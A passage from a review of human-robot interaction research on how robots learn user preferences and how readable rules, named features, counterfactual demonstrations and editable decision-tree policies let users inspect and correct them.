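The method that people liked least, which chose questions only for the information they would provide, may have learned their preferences at least as well as the others. In simulation, its estimates were more accurate than those of CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features, but less accurate with 16 or more. The user study had four features for the arm and six for the gestures. Dennler and colleagues could not check the accuracy with real people because their true preferences are unknown.

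The interface also had a button for viewing the robot's predicted best behaviour at any time, much like the preview that the earlier study lacked. Participants still rated the information-only method lowest for adaptation, so a preview may not make up for questions that never seem to improve. The study did not test whether participants could identify what the robot had learned, and a robot that seems to adapt can still be wrong about something the user has not yet seen.

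### Saying which feature is in doubt

Some people who taught the robot arm in Habibian and colleagues' study were unsure what to focus on when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by having the robot say what it is unsure about. It might say that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and ask the user to focus on that when comparing two paths.

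The robot first learns from demonstrations, which usually cover some features better than others. Someone showing an arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. Software sorts the features into three groups. It keeps the estimates for features the user taught well, discards the estimates for those taught poorly, and sets the weights of those that don't matter close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so the most informative questions tend to be about them.

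Twelve people tested the method in simulation, with and without the corrected estimates and with and without the spoken-style explanation on screen. After ten questions, each addition had significantly improved what the robot learned, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer, made their purpose clearer and lowered the workload. Yet participants showed no significant preference for any version. One said it was "definitely easier to teach the robot" with the explanation, but another liked weighing the features against each other.

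The simulations support that second participant's point about the method. When simulated users had taught only one feature poorly, answers that followed the explanation helped at first, but the robot's performance then declined. When people judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers don't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot's uncertainty decreases.

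The study also gave the robot a correct list of poorly taught features. In normal use, the software has to work out this list and may get it wrong. The explanation would then direct the user's attention away from the features that need more teaching. The user would have little reason to suspect this, because an explanation that identifies one feature as poorly taught seems to imply that the others were taught well.

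*EgoAsk* (2026), a study of teaching household robots about a user's belongings, found a similar uncertainty. People found it less of a burden to spot gaps in the robot's knowledge when it asked questions than when they led the teaching themselves. However, one participant could answer each question but did not know whether the robot had overlooked other information or did not need it. A list of what the robot has learned would help, since its questions cover only what its software has flagged as missing.

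### When hiding information earns more

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) shows that users do not always benefit from knowing what is going on inside the robot, although all these methods assume they do. It considers a person and a robot who both know the reward function they share. The person does not know the robot's type, such as whether it can lift large blocks. Both act at the same time, and the person updates their belief about the robot's type by watching it.

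In this setting, a transparent robot's actions lead the person to different beliefs depending on the robot's type, while an opaque robot's actions leave the person with the same belief whatever its type. A small example from the paper shows how hiding the type can help even though the robot and the person want the same thing.

The person and the robot together move a point along a line from 0 to 2, starting at 0.6. After five steps, they earn a reward of 1 if the point is at a block at 0, 2 if it is at a block at 2, and nothing otherwise. At each step, the person moves the point by 0.2 in either direction or leaves it. A capable robot moves it a further 0.1 in either direction, while a "confused" one can only move it 0.1 to the left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

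With a capable robot, the person can reach the far block by moving right at every step, since 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.1. With a confused robot, the same plan ends at 1.1 and earns nothing. Committing to the far block earns 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while the near block earns a certain 1 point. In Sagheb and colleagues' solution, both types of robot move left from the start, so the person never finds out which type they were working with.

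A capable robot could instead signal its type by moving right at the first step. The person would have to move right too, or the far block would soon be out of reach. Moving right would be worth trying if the person recognised the robot's type at once, because they could carry on with a capable robot, or turn back with a confused one and still reach the near block. The average would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

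The signal doesn't help a slow learner. Someone who, after the signal, puts the chance that the robot is capable at 30% values the far block at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points and turns back anyway. The people in the paper's example are slow learners. From another starting point, one who worked with a capable robot ended up putting the chance that it was capable at only 40%.

Sagheb and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern more generally. Opaque behaviour was optimal in more starting situations when there were fewer steps or when the person learned more slowly. With very few steps, it could be optimal even for a person who learned as fast as possible, because there was no time left to use the information.

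### What the opaque robots did in the user studies

The researchers compared the optimal opaque robot with one that received a bonus for revealing its type. In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time. They scored higher overall with the opaque robot (p < 0.05). The improvement was significant in passing and turning but not in parking.

In the in-person study, 13 people took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks. A capable arm could lift any block, while a confused one could lift only small blocks. Participants identified the type correctly 75% of the time with the transparent robot and 48% with the opaque one, about what guessing would give. They still scored higher with the opaque robot (p < 0.001). Participants in both studies showed no clear preference between the two robots.

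The scoring helps to explain this result. The team gained 0.5 points when both picked the same kind of block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while a taller block added only 0.1, so coordination was worth far more than height. People could anticipate the opaque robot because it picked the same block whatever its own type, whereas the transparent robot's choice varied with its type and was harder to guess.

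The opaque robot hid what it could do but made its expected action easier to predict. If transparency includes knowing what a robot will do next, it was the more transparent of the two in that respect. The experiments are better evidence against exaggerated signals than against informing users.

### Whether the argument applies to a robot in daily use

The argument for hiding what a robot has learned depends on the robot signalling through its actions, which takes time away from the task, as it did for Liu and colleagues' legible arm. A settings display avoids this delay, because the arm can follow the best path while a screen shows its speed. Getting an answer to a question takes the user some time, but users ask only when they have decided that the information is worth it.

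Displays take attention, and spoken messages can be even more distracting. A version of Sagheb and colleagues' argument therefore applies to unrequested messages during a short task, but much less to information the user gets only by looking or asking.

Daily use also lengthens the interaction. Although each bite takes seconds, a setting may last for months, so what the user learns about it at one meal is useful at the next. According to Sagheb and colleagues' analysis, longer interactions favour transparency. A feeding robot could move as directly as possible during each bite and show its settings between bites.

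A more basic difference is that Sagheb and colleagues' game assumes a shared objective. The robot has the right reward function from the start, and the only unknown is what it can do. An adaptive robot may have misheard a request or learned the wrong weights, so that it efficiently pursues something the user doesn't want. The game rules out this mistake, so its calculations assign no value to information that would help the user correct it.

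## Robots that store preferences as rules or named features

Users could catch wrongly learned preferences more easily if they could read them. Some newer systems store what they learn in words, either as rules such as "always serve drinks cold" or as named features such as "distance to electronics". A user can object to one of these entries before it causes trouble, but only if the interface shows them. A robot that accepts corrections without showing what it has learned leaves the user to judge each change by what the robot does next.

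CLIPR, a system from 2026, showed people its rules but did not let them edit the rules directly. FLEX, also from 2026, lets people correct a robot's features in ordinary language, but the interface in its user study showed only the robot's movements.

### Turning a conversation into rules

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) designed CLIPR for requests that several actions would satisfy. If someone asks for a drink to go with a sandwich, then iced green tea, water and coffee all qualify, so the robot needs to know the person's tastes to choose well.

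CLIPR starts with a set of sample requests, each with possible actions but no record of which one the user would prefer. A language model compares the samples with the conversation so far to find an attribute that differs between the options and that the user has not yet settled. For example, if some drinks are hot and others cold, and temperature has not come up, the model asks about it. It keeps asking questions until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a question limit. It then writes a numbered list of rules, which it consults each time it chooses an action.

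The paper gives an excerpt from one participant's conversation:

| Question | Answer | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Should a drink with a meal be cold or hot? | "Cold, always." | Always serve drinks cold |
| Should cold drinks be caffeinated, sweet or plain? | Plain or lightly sweet, and no caffeine after 2 pm | Prefer plain or lightly sweet drinks; avoid caffeine after lunch |

Two of these rules don't quite match the user's answers. The user was asked about the temperature of drinks with a meal, but the rule covers every drink, so a request for coffee at ten in the morning might produce an iced one. The other rule replaces 2 pm with "after lunch", so the user might not get a coffee at one o'clock. Perhaps this user wants every drink cold and eats lunch at two. If not, the rules have the wrong scope, much as when Whitneck asked FEAST for a button to end sips and got one for every tool.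 But a user who reads the list can notice this before asking for coffee.

A rule can also last longer than the user intended. *CarryOn* (2026), a system for assistive robots, keeps a readable file of preferences for each user. The language model is instructed to store standing requests, such as "always cook 2 eggs from now on", and to leave out requests for a single occasion, such as "no salt this time". If the model stored the salt request by mistake, the robot might leave out salt for weeks before the user thought to check the file.

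### When CLIPR asks again

CLIPR also learns from feedback on its decisions. After each one, the user either accepts it or names the action they would have preferred. The software records the share of correct decisions in each batch and considers asking another question if:

μ − a > ασ

Here, a is the share in the latest batch, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across all batches so far, and α sets how large a drop has to be. The researchers mostly used an α of 1.5. Suppose the shares in five batches are 90%, 90%, 80%, 90% and 60%. The mean is 82% and the standard deviation is 11.7 points. The latest batch is 22 points below the mean, which is more than 1.5 standard deviations (17.5 points), so CLIPR investigates the drop.

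The language model then decides whether the errors suggest a gap in the rules, asks the user about it, and decides whether the answer calls for a revision. The software adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last change.

This spares users many questions, but some errors never trigger one. If CLIPR got 60% of decisions right in every batch, its accuracy would never drop, so it would investigate nothing beyond an automatic check at the start. It also would not ask about a rule that has not yet affected a decision. For example, the rule "Always serve drinks cold" would cause no mistakes with someone who had only asked for iced tea.

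The test on past decisions has the same weakness. In one experiment, a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, which led to 33 proposed revisions. The test rejected 25 and accepted eight, some of which probably contained mistakes that could not be detected from the past decisions.

### Whether people saw the rules and could edit them

Hyk and Saisubramanian first tested CLIPR on three sets of household requests, using a language model to simulate a user with fixed preferences. AmbiK contains kitchen instructions, Housekeep covers where to put objects, and Mobile Manipulation covers which object to fetch. The table shows how often each method chose the preferred action, averaged over four language models.

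| Method | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE: a similar conversation, kept as a transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER: preferences inferred from corrections | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| TidyBot: rules summarised from labelled examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Labelled examples alone | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| No information about preferences | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

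The most useful comparison is with GATE, because both methods interview the user but only CLIPR turns the answers into rules. The rules seem to make the answers easier for the model to apply. They also often worked when the researchers gave them to a different language model, so their meaning must be largely in the text rather than in a shorthand that only the original model could use. CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER.

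Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on 55 decisions. On the 14 that resembled the sample requests, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On the 41 less familiar ones, the figures were 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not significant. CLIPR could ask for clarification after making errors, which may account for some of its advantage over GATE.

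The study interface displayed the rules, and 96.7% of participants agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. Participants could influence the rules by answering CLIPR's questions, but the paper describes no way for them to rewrite, delete or add rules themselves. Since the rules are ordinary text, a developer could easily add this feature.

It is unclear how carefully people checked the list. Nearly all approved of it, yet CLIPR got 16% of the familiar decisions wrong. The language model may have applied good rules badly. The list may also have left something out, which is harder to notice than a mistake in a listed rule. A stricter test would insert a wrong rule and count how many people find it.

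### Other robots with readable rules

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) used a similar approach with ten adults with paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching things for a meal and commented in their own words. A language model turned the comments into decision trees for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it notified the user. For example, a user who found it uncomfortable when the robot approached from the side might prefer it to keep a greater distance when doing so.

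Participants took about six minutes on average to give comments. When the same people had to choose between pairs of robot behaviours, they got through only about 41 of 153 comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Participants reviewed the finished policies and reported that they clearly understood what the robot would do. The study ended there, so they could not revise a policy after living with it.

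In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) come closer to offering editable rules. Their mobile robot stores each preference with the conditions in which it applies, such as the room, the lighting and whether people are present. They write that users can inspect or modify these rules. But the 24 participants only rated the rules and explanations generated from their preferences, and the robot did not act on them during the study.

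Users may not be able to predict what the robot will do even from a correct rule. In this system, a second language model converts the rules into four numbers, which set the importance of an efficient route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. In tests on a real robot in a home kitchen, when the researchers asked for efficiency, the average path shortened from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the average speed also fell, from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. By those averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14, which a user who had read a rule about taking the shortest route would be unlikely to expect.

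### Correcting the features a robot uses

A robot with the reward function R = θ·Φ can have the wrong weights θ or the wrong list of features Φ. If the list doesn't include the distance to a laptop, no choice of weights will make the robot keep away from laptops in general. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which corrects the list using the user's words and sets the weights using demonstrations.

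Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee. Its list includes the distance to a wooden bowl, perhaps because of an earlier correction, but nothing about the laptop on the table. The user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX responds in three steps:

1. **Add.** A language model checks whether the existing features account for the correction. The bowl does not, so the model names a new feature, distance to the laptop, and writes code to calculate it.
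2. **Generalise.** The model works out the purpose of the correction, which is presumably to protect devices from liquid. It then looks for a matching property in the software's description of the objects. The laptop's properties include "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". The model chooses "electronic", and the feature becomes distance to electronics.
3. **Mask.** The model considers each feature in turn and removes any that the task does not need, in this case the distance to the bowl.

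The robot then uses demonstrations to learn new weights for the edited list. Masking comes last so that the model evaluates each feature in its final form.

The user did not mention the bowl or any device other than the laptop. FLEX's inferences are reasonable, but if the user did want the cup near the bowl, FLEX has dropped that preference without telling them. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX relies on common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual ones. FLEX also ignores degree, so if the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it does not use the words "even further" to change the weight.

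### How well FLEX's edits worked

The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods. ALGAE only adds features. MFE starts with an exhaustive list and removes what seems irrelevant. USF asks the language model to rewrite the whole list at once. The measure was normalised reward:

(R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

A score of 1 means the robot took the best possible path according to the true preferences, and 0 means the worst. The first test used simulated grids in which a robot had to avoid hazards. The scenarios differed in which edits the initial list needed. In one, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the ideal edit was to avoid all heat sources and disregard the fridge.

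| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so the scenarios suit it. Still, USF's uneven results suggest that a language model does better with separate steps than with a single instruction to fix the list.

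When the researchers ran each of FLEX's editing operations separately 105 times, adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of edits that used all three operations would contain at least one error.

A second test gave a simulated arm five corrections in a row, with different objects on the table each time. Besides the coffee task, the arm had to keep a lit candle away from flammable things and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and continued to do well. The other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features.

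Twelve people then typed their own corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and MFE while watching the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than MFE only for understanding their intent. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The researchers also combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences by the end of the sequence.

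### Mistakes that a good path can hide

FLEX assumes that the user watches the robot's path, compares it with the path they have in mind, and describes what is wrong. The study interface therefore had buttons to replay the robot's current path and the ideal one, three camera views, and a box for typing corrections. As described, it did not include the feature list or any report of what an edit had changed.

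Participants therefore had only the robot's movements to go on when they rated one of the survey statements, which was about whether the robot had wrongly updated aspects of the task that they did not want to change. They also saw a replay of the ideal path, which a robot in someone's home could not provide before learning that person's preferences.

The researchers' example of five corrections shows what a user can miss by watching the robot. In this version, "Don't spill on my laptop" adds only the laptop. Later, there is a phone next to the laptop, so the arm avoids both by avoiding the laptop, and the user says "Good". The user discovers the mistake only when the laptop is gone and the arm carries the coffee too close to the phone.

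The same correction could produce a feature that is too broad. The descriptions list both the laptop and the phone as "metal", so a language model might choose that property instead of "electronic". The table compares the three possibilities, with a steel bowl added as an invented test case.

| Feature the robot stored | Laptop alone | Laptop and phone together | Phone alone | Steel bowl alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
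| Distance to laptop | avoids it | avoids both | ignores it | ignores it |
| Distance to electronics | avoids it | avoids both | avoids it | ignores it |
| Distance to metal objects | avoids it | avoids both | avoids it | avoids it |

In the first two scenes, the robot behaves the same way whichever feature it has stored, so the user can't tell which one it is by watching but could tell immediately from its name. The broad version might go unnoticed for longest, since an unnecessary detour around a bowl does no damage and the user may not bother to complain.

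FLEX already has names for its features, so it could easily report changes to the user, such as "Now avoiding all electronics. No longer considering the bowl." The user could then object to either change before the robot handles the next cup of coffee.

### Showing what the robot would have done

Naming features has limits too, because people don't always know how a named feature affects the robot's behaviour. An earlier method, from *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* by Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), shows the user what the robot would have done if one thing in the scene had been different. They call this a counterfactual demonstration.

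In one example, someone asks a household robot for a mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The robot learned at the factory to handle ceramic and metal mugs, but this mug is glass. The user might reasonably blame the table or the mug's position.

To find the cause, the software needs one demonstration of the right behaviour from the user. It then edits the colours, shapes or materials in the image of the scene and runs the robot's policy on each edited version. It looks for the fewest edits that make the robot's actions match the demonstration at every step, within a set tolerance. Here, changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough. The user sees the robot fail with the glass mug and succeed with a ceramic one, and the software asks the user whether the material should matter.

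If the user says no, the software makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and retrains the robot on them. If the user says yes, perhaps because they consider the glass object a cup rather than a mug, it does not make the copies. The display helps the user diagnose the failure.

Peng and colleagues tested this with 20 people in three simulated settings, two about navigation and one about moving objects on a table. Each person completed 12 tasks, giving 240 responses. People identified the cause of a failure significantly more often with the counterfactual than from the robot's behaviour alone (p < 0.001 in every setting). The benefit was largest in the tabletop setting, which had 29 possible shapes and 81 colours. According to the paper, participants answered once from behaviour alone and again after seeing the counterfactual, so part of the gain may come from having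 a second try.

Participants also had to recognise when a difference mattered. If the task was to go to the blue object, for instance, a counterfactual with a red object was not a valid substitute. Participants rejected such counterfactuals 79% of the time, so about a fifth of these answers could have taught the robot to ignore something important.

A small pilot study suggests that users may struggle when shown only a list of features. Five people tried to pick the relevant concepts, such as the shape or colour of an object, without counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two chose too many because they were unsure how the concepts would affect the robot. The other three chose too few because they did not consider how the scene might change. When the task involved a blue pan, they selected its colour but not its shape because it did not occur to them that the target might be something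 other than a pan. A list that includes "distance to electronics" might need a picture beside it showing what the arm would do with only a phone on the table.

To create counterfactual demonstrations, the software needs a list of concepts that might vary and a way to edit them realistically. Peng and colleagues tried every possible edit, which would take too long in a cluttered home. As designed, the process begins only after the user reports a failure, so it would not reveal the laptop-only feature while the phone was still next to the laptop.

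### Naming a gap or watching for it

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they understand the gaps in its knowledge of their preferences. Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tested whether people can find such a gap by watching. The robot names a feature it is unsure about, as in their work on comparing paths, but then asks for more demonstrations. The software chooses features that vary widely between the user's first demonstrations, because the user may not care about them or may have been concentrating on something else.

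Twelve people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either named the feature it was unsure about, first performed the task as it had learned it, or only asked for more demonstrations. Normalised reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.016 when people watched the robot first and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. These two results did not differ significantly, so watching the robot gave people no measurable help, even though the researchers had told them all four goals of the task.

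The differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the gain came from the learning software, which gave the named feature extra weight on the assumption that people had attended to it. As in the researchers' other study, the robot always named the right feature.

A robot could also check a stored preference with the user before first acting on it. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) describes a planned system that weighs arguments from several people, such as a patient and a caregiver. Because this calculation is fast, the robot could work out how a change would affect later decisions, warn the user and wait for confirmation. With CLIPR's rule about cold drinks, the robot could ask whether the rule includes morning coffee before pouring any over ice. Civit has not yet tested the warnings with users.

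## Letting users inspect and edit a robot's or game partner's policy

A rule such as "always serve drinks cold" records a preference, but the software still chooses the action. A policy determines what the robot does in every situation, so a user who could read and edit it could correct the behaviour directly. FEAST lets users do some of this by changing the settings in its behaviour trees.

In the main test of this idea, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a cooking video game with a software partner. Some could read the partner's policy between rounds, some could also rewrite it, and others could do neither. This design separates the benefit of seeing a policy from the benefit of changing it.

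### Learning a policy as a tree

In the game, Overcooked-AI, two cooks work in a small kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both get the same score.

Paleja and colleagues first tried a partner from earlier research. In one kitchen, players can save walking by passing ingredients across a central counter. When the human player put an onion there, the partner stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the player instead walked round the kitchen as the partner did, the team scored 40. The player could not find out why the partner had stopped or get it to use the counter.

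For their own partner, the researchers used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. Each question is about one of 13 facts, such as what a player is holding. Each endpoint, or leaf, lists possible actions, such as fetching an onion, and the probability of each. Separate software plans the walking.

Such trees are hard to train, because training works through many small adjustments and a yes-or-no answer can't change by a small amount. The researchers started from a softer question:

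y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of facts, w gives a weight to each, b is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer moves from 0 to 1. When the partner plays, each question uses a single fact and has a yes-or-no answer. The training software calculates its adjustments using the soft version, which allows answers between 0 and 1.

Small trees learned poorly, so the researchers trained trees with 256 leaves. A pruning program then removed branches that no situation could reach, for instance because an earlier question had already settled the answer to a later one. This reduced the tree to two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other, without changing the partner's behaviour. A tree with two leaves has only one question, so the partner in the first kitchen was very simple.

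### One tree and one edit

This invented tree has the same form:

- Is the partner holding an onion?
  - Yes: put it in the pot (100%)
  - No: fetch an onion (90%) or wait (10%)

Suppose the user wants an onion from the partner to cook with tomatoes, because mixed soups earn more. The editor lets users add or remove questions, choose which fact a question tests, and change the actions and their probabilities. A tree can grow to a depth of four, with up to 16 leaves. The user adds a question and removes the waiting:

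- Is the partner holding an onion?
  - Yes: is there already an onion on the counter?
    - Yes: put the onion in the pot (100%)
    - No: put the onion on the counter (100%)
  - No: fetch an onion (100%)

The partner now keeps one onion on the counter for the user and cooks with the rest. A simpler edit would have replaced "put it in the pot" with "put it on the counter", but then the partner would have carried onions to the counter all game and never cooked. Both versions are easy to read, but the user still has to work out what each would make the partner do over a 200-step game.

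### Seeing the policy and changing it

The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of five conditions:

| Condition | Starting policy | Visible to the user? | Changes between rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Tree | Yes | Yes, by the user |
| Self-revising tree | Tree | Yes | Yes, by more training |
| Visible tree | Tree | Yes | No |
| Hidden tree | Tree | No | No |
| Neural network | Network trained with 96 varied partners | No | No |

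The self-revising partner used the person's recent play to update its model of that person, then trained with the model for five minutes. It kept the new tree only if the tree did better in simulation.

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens and tried to get their best score in the last round. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass things to each other. In Optional Collaboration, they could work alone to make soups worth 30 points or combine ingredients to make soups worth 50.

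| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Visible against hidden tree, last round | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Editable against visible tree, last round | No significant difference | Editable tree better |
| Network against editable tree, last round | Network better | No significant difference |
| Network against self-revising tree, last round | Network ahead, just short of significance | Network better |
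| Network against visible or hidden tree, last round | Network better | Network better |
| Significant improvement from first round to last | None | Editable and self-revising trees |

The visible and hidden trees were the same policy, so the first row isolates the effect of seeing it. The researchers found no effect. A player who can see why a partner plays badly but can't change its policy can only work around its mistakes. The second row isolates the effect of being able to change a visible policy, which helped in the second kitchen.

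With ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree. The tree also had only one or two questions, so people may have learned little from it that they couldn't learn by watching. The researchers measured scores and opinions, but not whether people could predict what the partner would do. *Editable XAI* (2026), which compares read-only with editable decision trees, measures prediction by checking whether the participant's answer matches the AI's.

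In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants either read documentation about their AI partner, practised with it, or had no preparation before a simulated surveillance mission. Those who read the documentation adopted sophisticated strategies fastest, but they also became too cautious to score highly.

People with the hidden tree also did badly, so the neural network's lead does not show that hiding a policy helps. The network was a better player from the start. With its simulated partner, it had scored 403 in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the tree had scored 315 and 171.

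Several participants with the editor overcame this disadvantage in Forced Coordination, beating the network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds. But the editing group's average score there fell after the first round and recovered only in the last. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the teams were going through a normal period of adjustment. Bad edits could have had the same effect, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

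In the second kitchen, people felt they worked more fluently with a partner they had edited than with one that revised itself. They also rated the editable partner about as highly as the network.

### Who could use the editor

People who knew decision trees well improved more over the rounds in the second kitchen (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the last one. Gaming experience made no significant difference. The analysis of final scores included people who never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees may partly reflect general technical skill.

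Usability ratings of the interface varied widely, with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Some users rated it above 75 and others below 35. The participants were 18 to 32 years old and mostly studied engineering, so many people who might want a feeding robot would probably find the editor harder to use. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people describe changes in ordinary language and simulating an edited policy before the next round.

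### Rules laid over a learned policy

An earlier method, presented in *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays* (Brawer, Ghose and colleagues, 2023), turns each spoken command into an if-then rule called an overlay. The overlay adjusts the probabilities of the robot's actions but leaves the learned policy intact. FLEX instead changes the features a robot considers.

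There are three kinds of overlay. A prohibitory overlay makes the actions it covers less likely, and a permissive one makes them more likely. A transfer overlay moves probability from one action to another, for example when the user wants the robot to give instructions instead of doing the task itself.

Suppose a robot making breakfast can pour milk, tell the user to pour it, or add nuts. The table shows how each overlay would change the robot's choice. In this invented example, the prohibition multiplies an action's probability by 0.1 and the permission multiplies it by 5. The software then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1.

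| Policy | Pour milk | Tell the user to pour | Add nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prohibit nuts | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Transfer from pouring to telling | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Permit nuts | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The prohibition reduces 0.30 to 0.03 and the total to 0.73, so the probability of pouring rises from 0.60 to 0.60 / 0.73 = 0.82. The robot does not need retraining, and the overlay takes effect only when its conditions are met, such as when the robot is making oatmeal.

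Because the learned policy stays the same underneath, removing an overlay restores the earlier behaviour exactly. FEAST's users had no such option.

Users can combine overlays, but they may be surprised that the result depends on the order in which the software applies them. In the example, someone might say "let me do the pouring", which transfers probability to the spoken instruction, and also "stop giving me instructions". The probability of an instruction ends up at 67% if the software applies the prohibition first, and at 19% if it applies the transfer first. Each rule is clear by itself, but users would not see this conflict in a list of rules unless the list also showed the resulting probabilities.

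Brawer and colleagues say that overlays explain the robot's current strategy. Overlays make the user's changes clear, but the learned policy underneath may still be opaque. For example, a user who has prohibited nuts can read that rule and still not know why the robot was going to add them.

The researchers tested the method on breakfast tasks in simulation and on a physical robot. The meals combined oatmeal or cereal with one of several side dishes, and the commands followed fixed templates. The tests were a proof of concept, meant to check whether overlays could redirect the robot. They do not show whether people who did not design the system could keep track of several rules or work out which one caused a mistake.

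### What people learned by arranging a robot's actions

Building a policy might also teach people how the robot works. *Improving HRI through Robot Architecture Transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) tested this online with 81 people and a simulated robot. The robot's control system, FAMILIAR, consists of behaviours. Each has an action, conditions that must hold before it starts, and sometimes another behaviour that must finish first. For instance, the robot might start following a person once it can see them and has received the right command. It runs one behaviour at a time.

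Participants had to teach the robot three regions of an apartment within 30 minutes. They moved a figure into the robot's view, typed a command to make it follow, led it to a region and typed a second command to make it store the location.

Everyone first watched a roughly eight-minute video explaining the control system. Half then used an editor to build the sequence of behaviours, while the others watched a video about it. During the task, about half of each group had a live display that marked conditions as met or unmet and highlighted the current behaviour. The rest saw only a static diagram.

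| Condition | Questions about behaviours answered correctly | Participants who taught all three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither editor nor live display | 35% | 65% |
| Live display | 45% | 81% |
| Editor | 70% | 60% |
| Both | 58% | 60% |

Each question had three possible answers, so people who guessed would get about 33% right. Overall, those who used the editor knew significantly more about the control system (p = 0.006), mainly because they understood behaviours better (p = 0.002). They did not know significantly more about the robot's sensors, its actions, the order of its behaviours or how it chose between them. They knew more about conditions, but the difference was not significant.

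The live display showed how the robot chose its behaviour, but it did not significantly improve participants' knowledge of this. A similar display had helped viewers understand the small robot that roamed a pen in search of people, but those viewers had not first watched a detailed explanation. More people completed the task with the live display alone than with neither aid, though the difference was small (17 of 21 people against 13 of 20).

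Participants who succeeded at the task knew more about the robot's behaviours, conditions and selection process. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that this knowledge helps people work with the robot. But participants took the knowledge test after the task, so some may have learned the answers by succeeding.

The editor took time and lowered usability ratings. Of the 18 people who failed to teach the robot even one region, 14 had been assigned the editor. They either finished building the sequence late or never finished it, often because they struggled with conditions and the order of behaviours. The tutorial told participants what to enter so that everyone built the same sequence. The study therefore tested whether building a correct policy teaches people about it, but not whether they could find and repair a wrong one.

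Some people also kept writing to the robot as if it were a chatbot that would always reply, although a button in the chat window opened a list of the commands it understood. The chat window may have encouraged this mistake. Others got the robot to follow them to a region but never gave the second command.

### Whether readable policies have to perform worse

Paleja and colleagues see a trade-off between policies that users can edit and policies that are easy to train. In their simulations, the editable tree scored 22% lower than the network in the first kitchen and 42% lower in the second, so users of the editor had to make up this difference before they gained anything.

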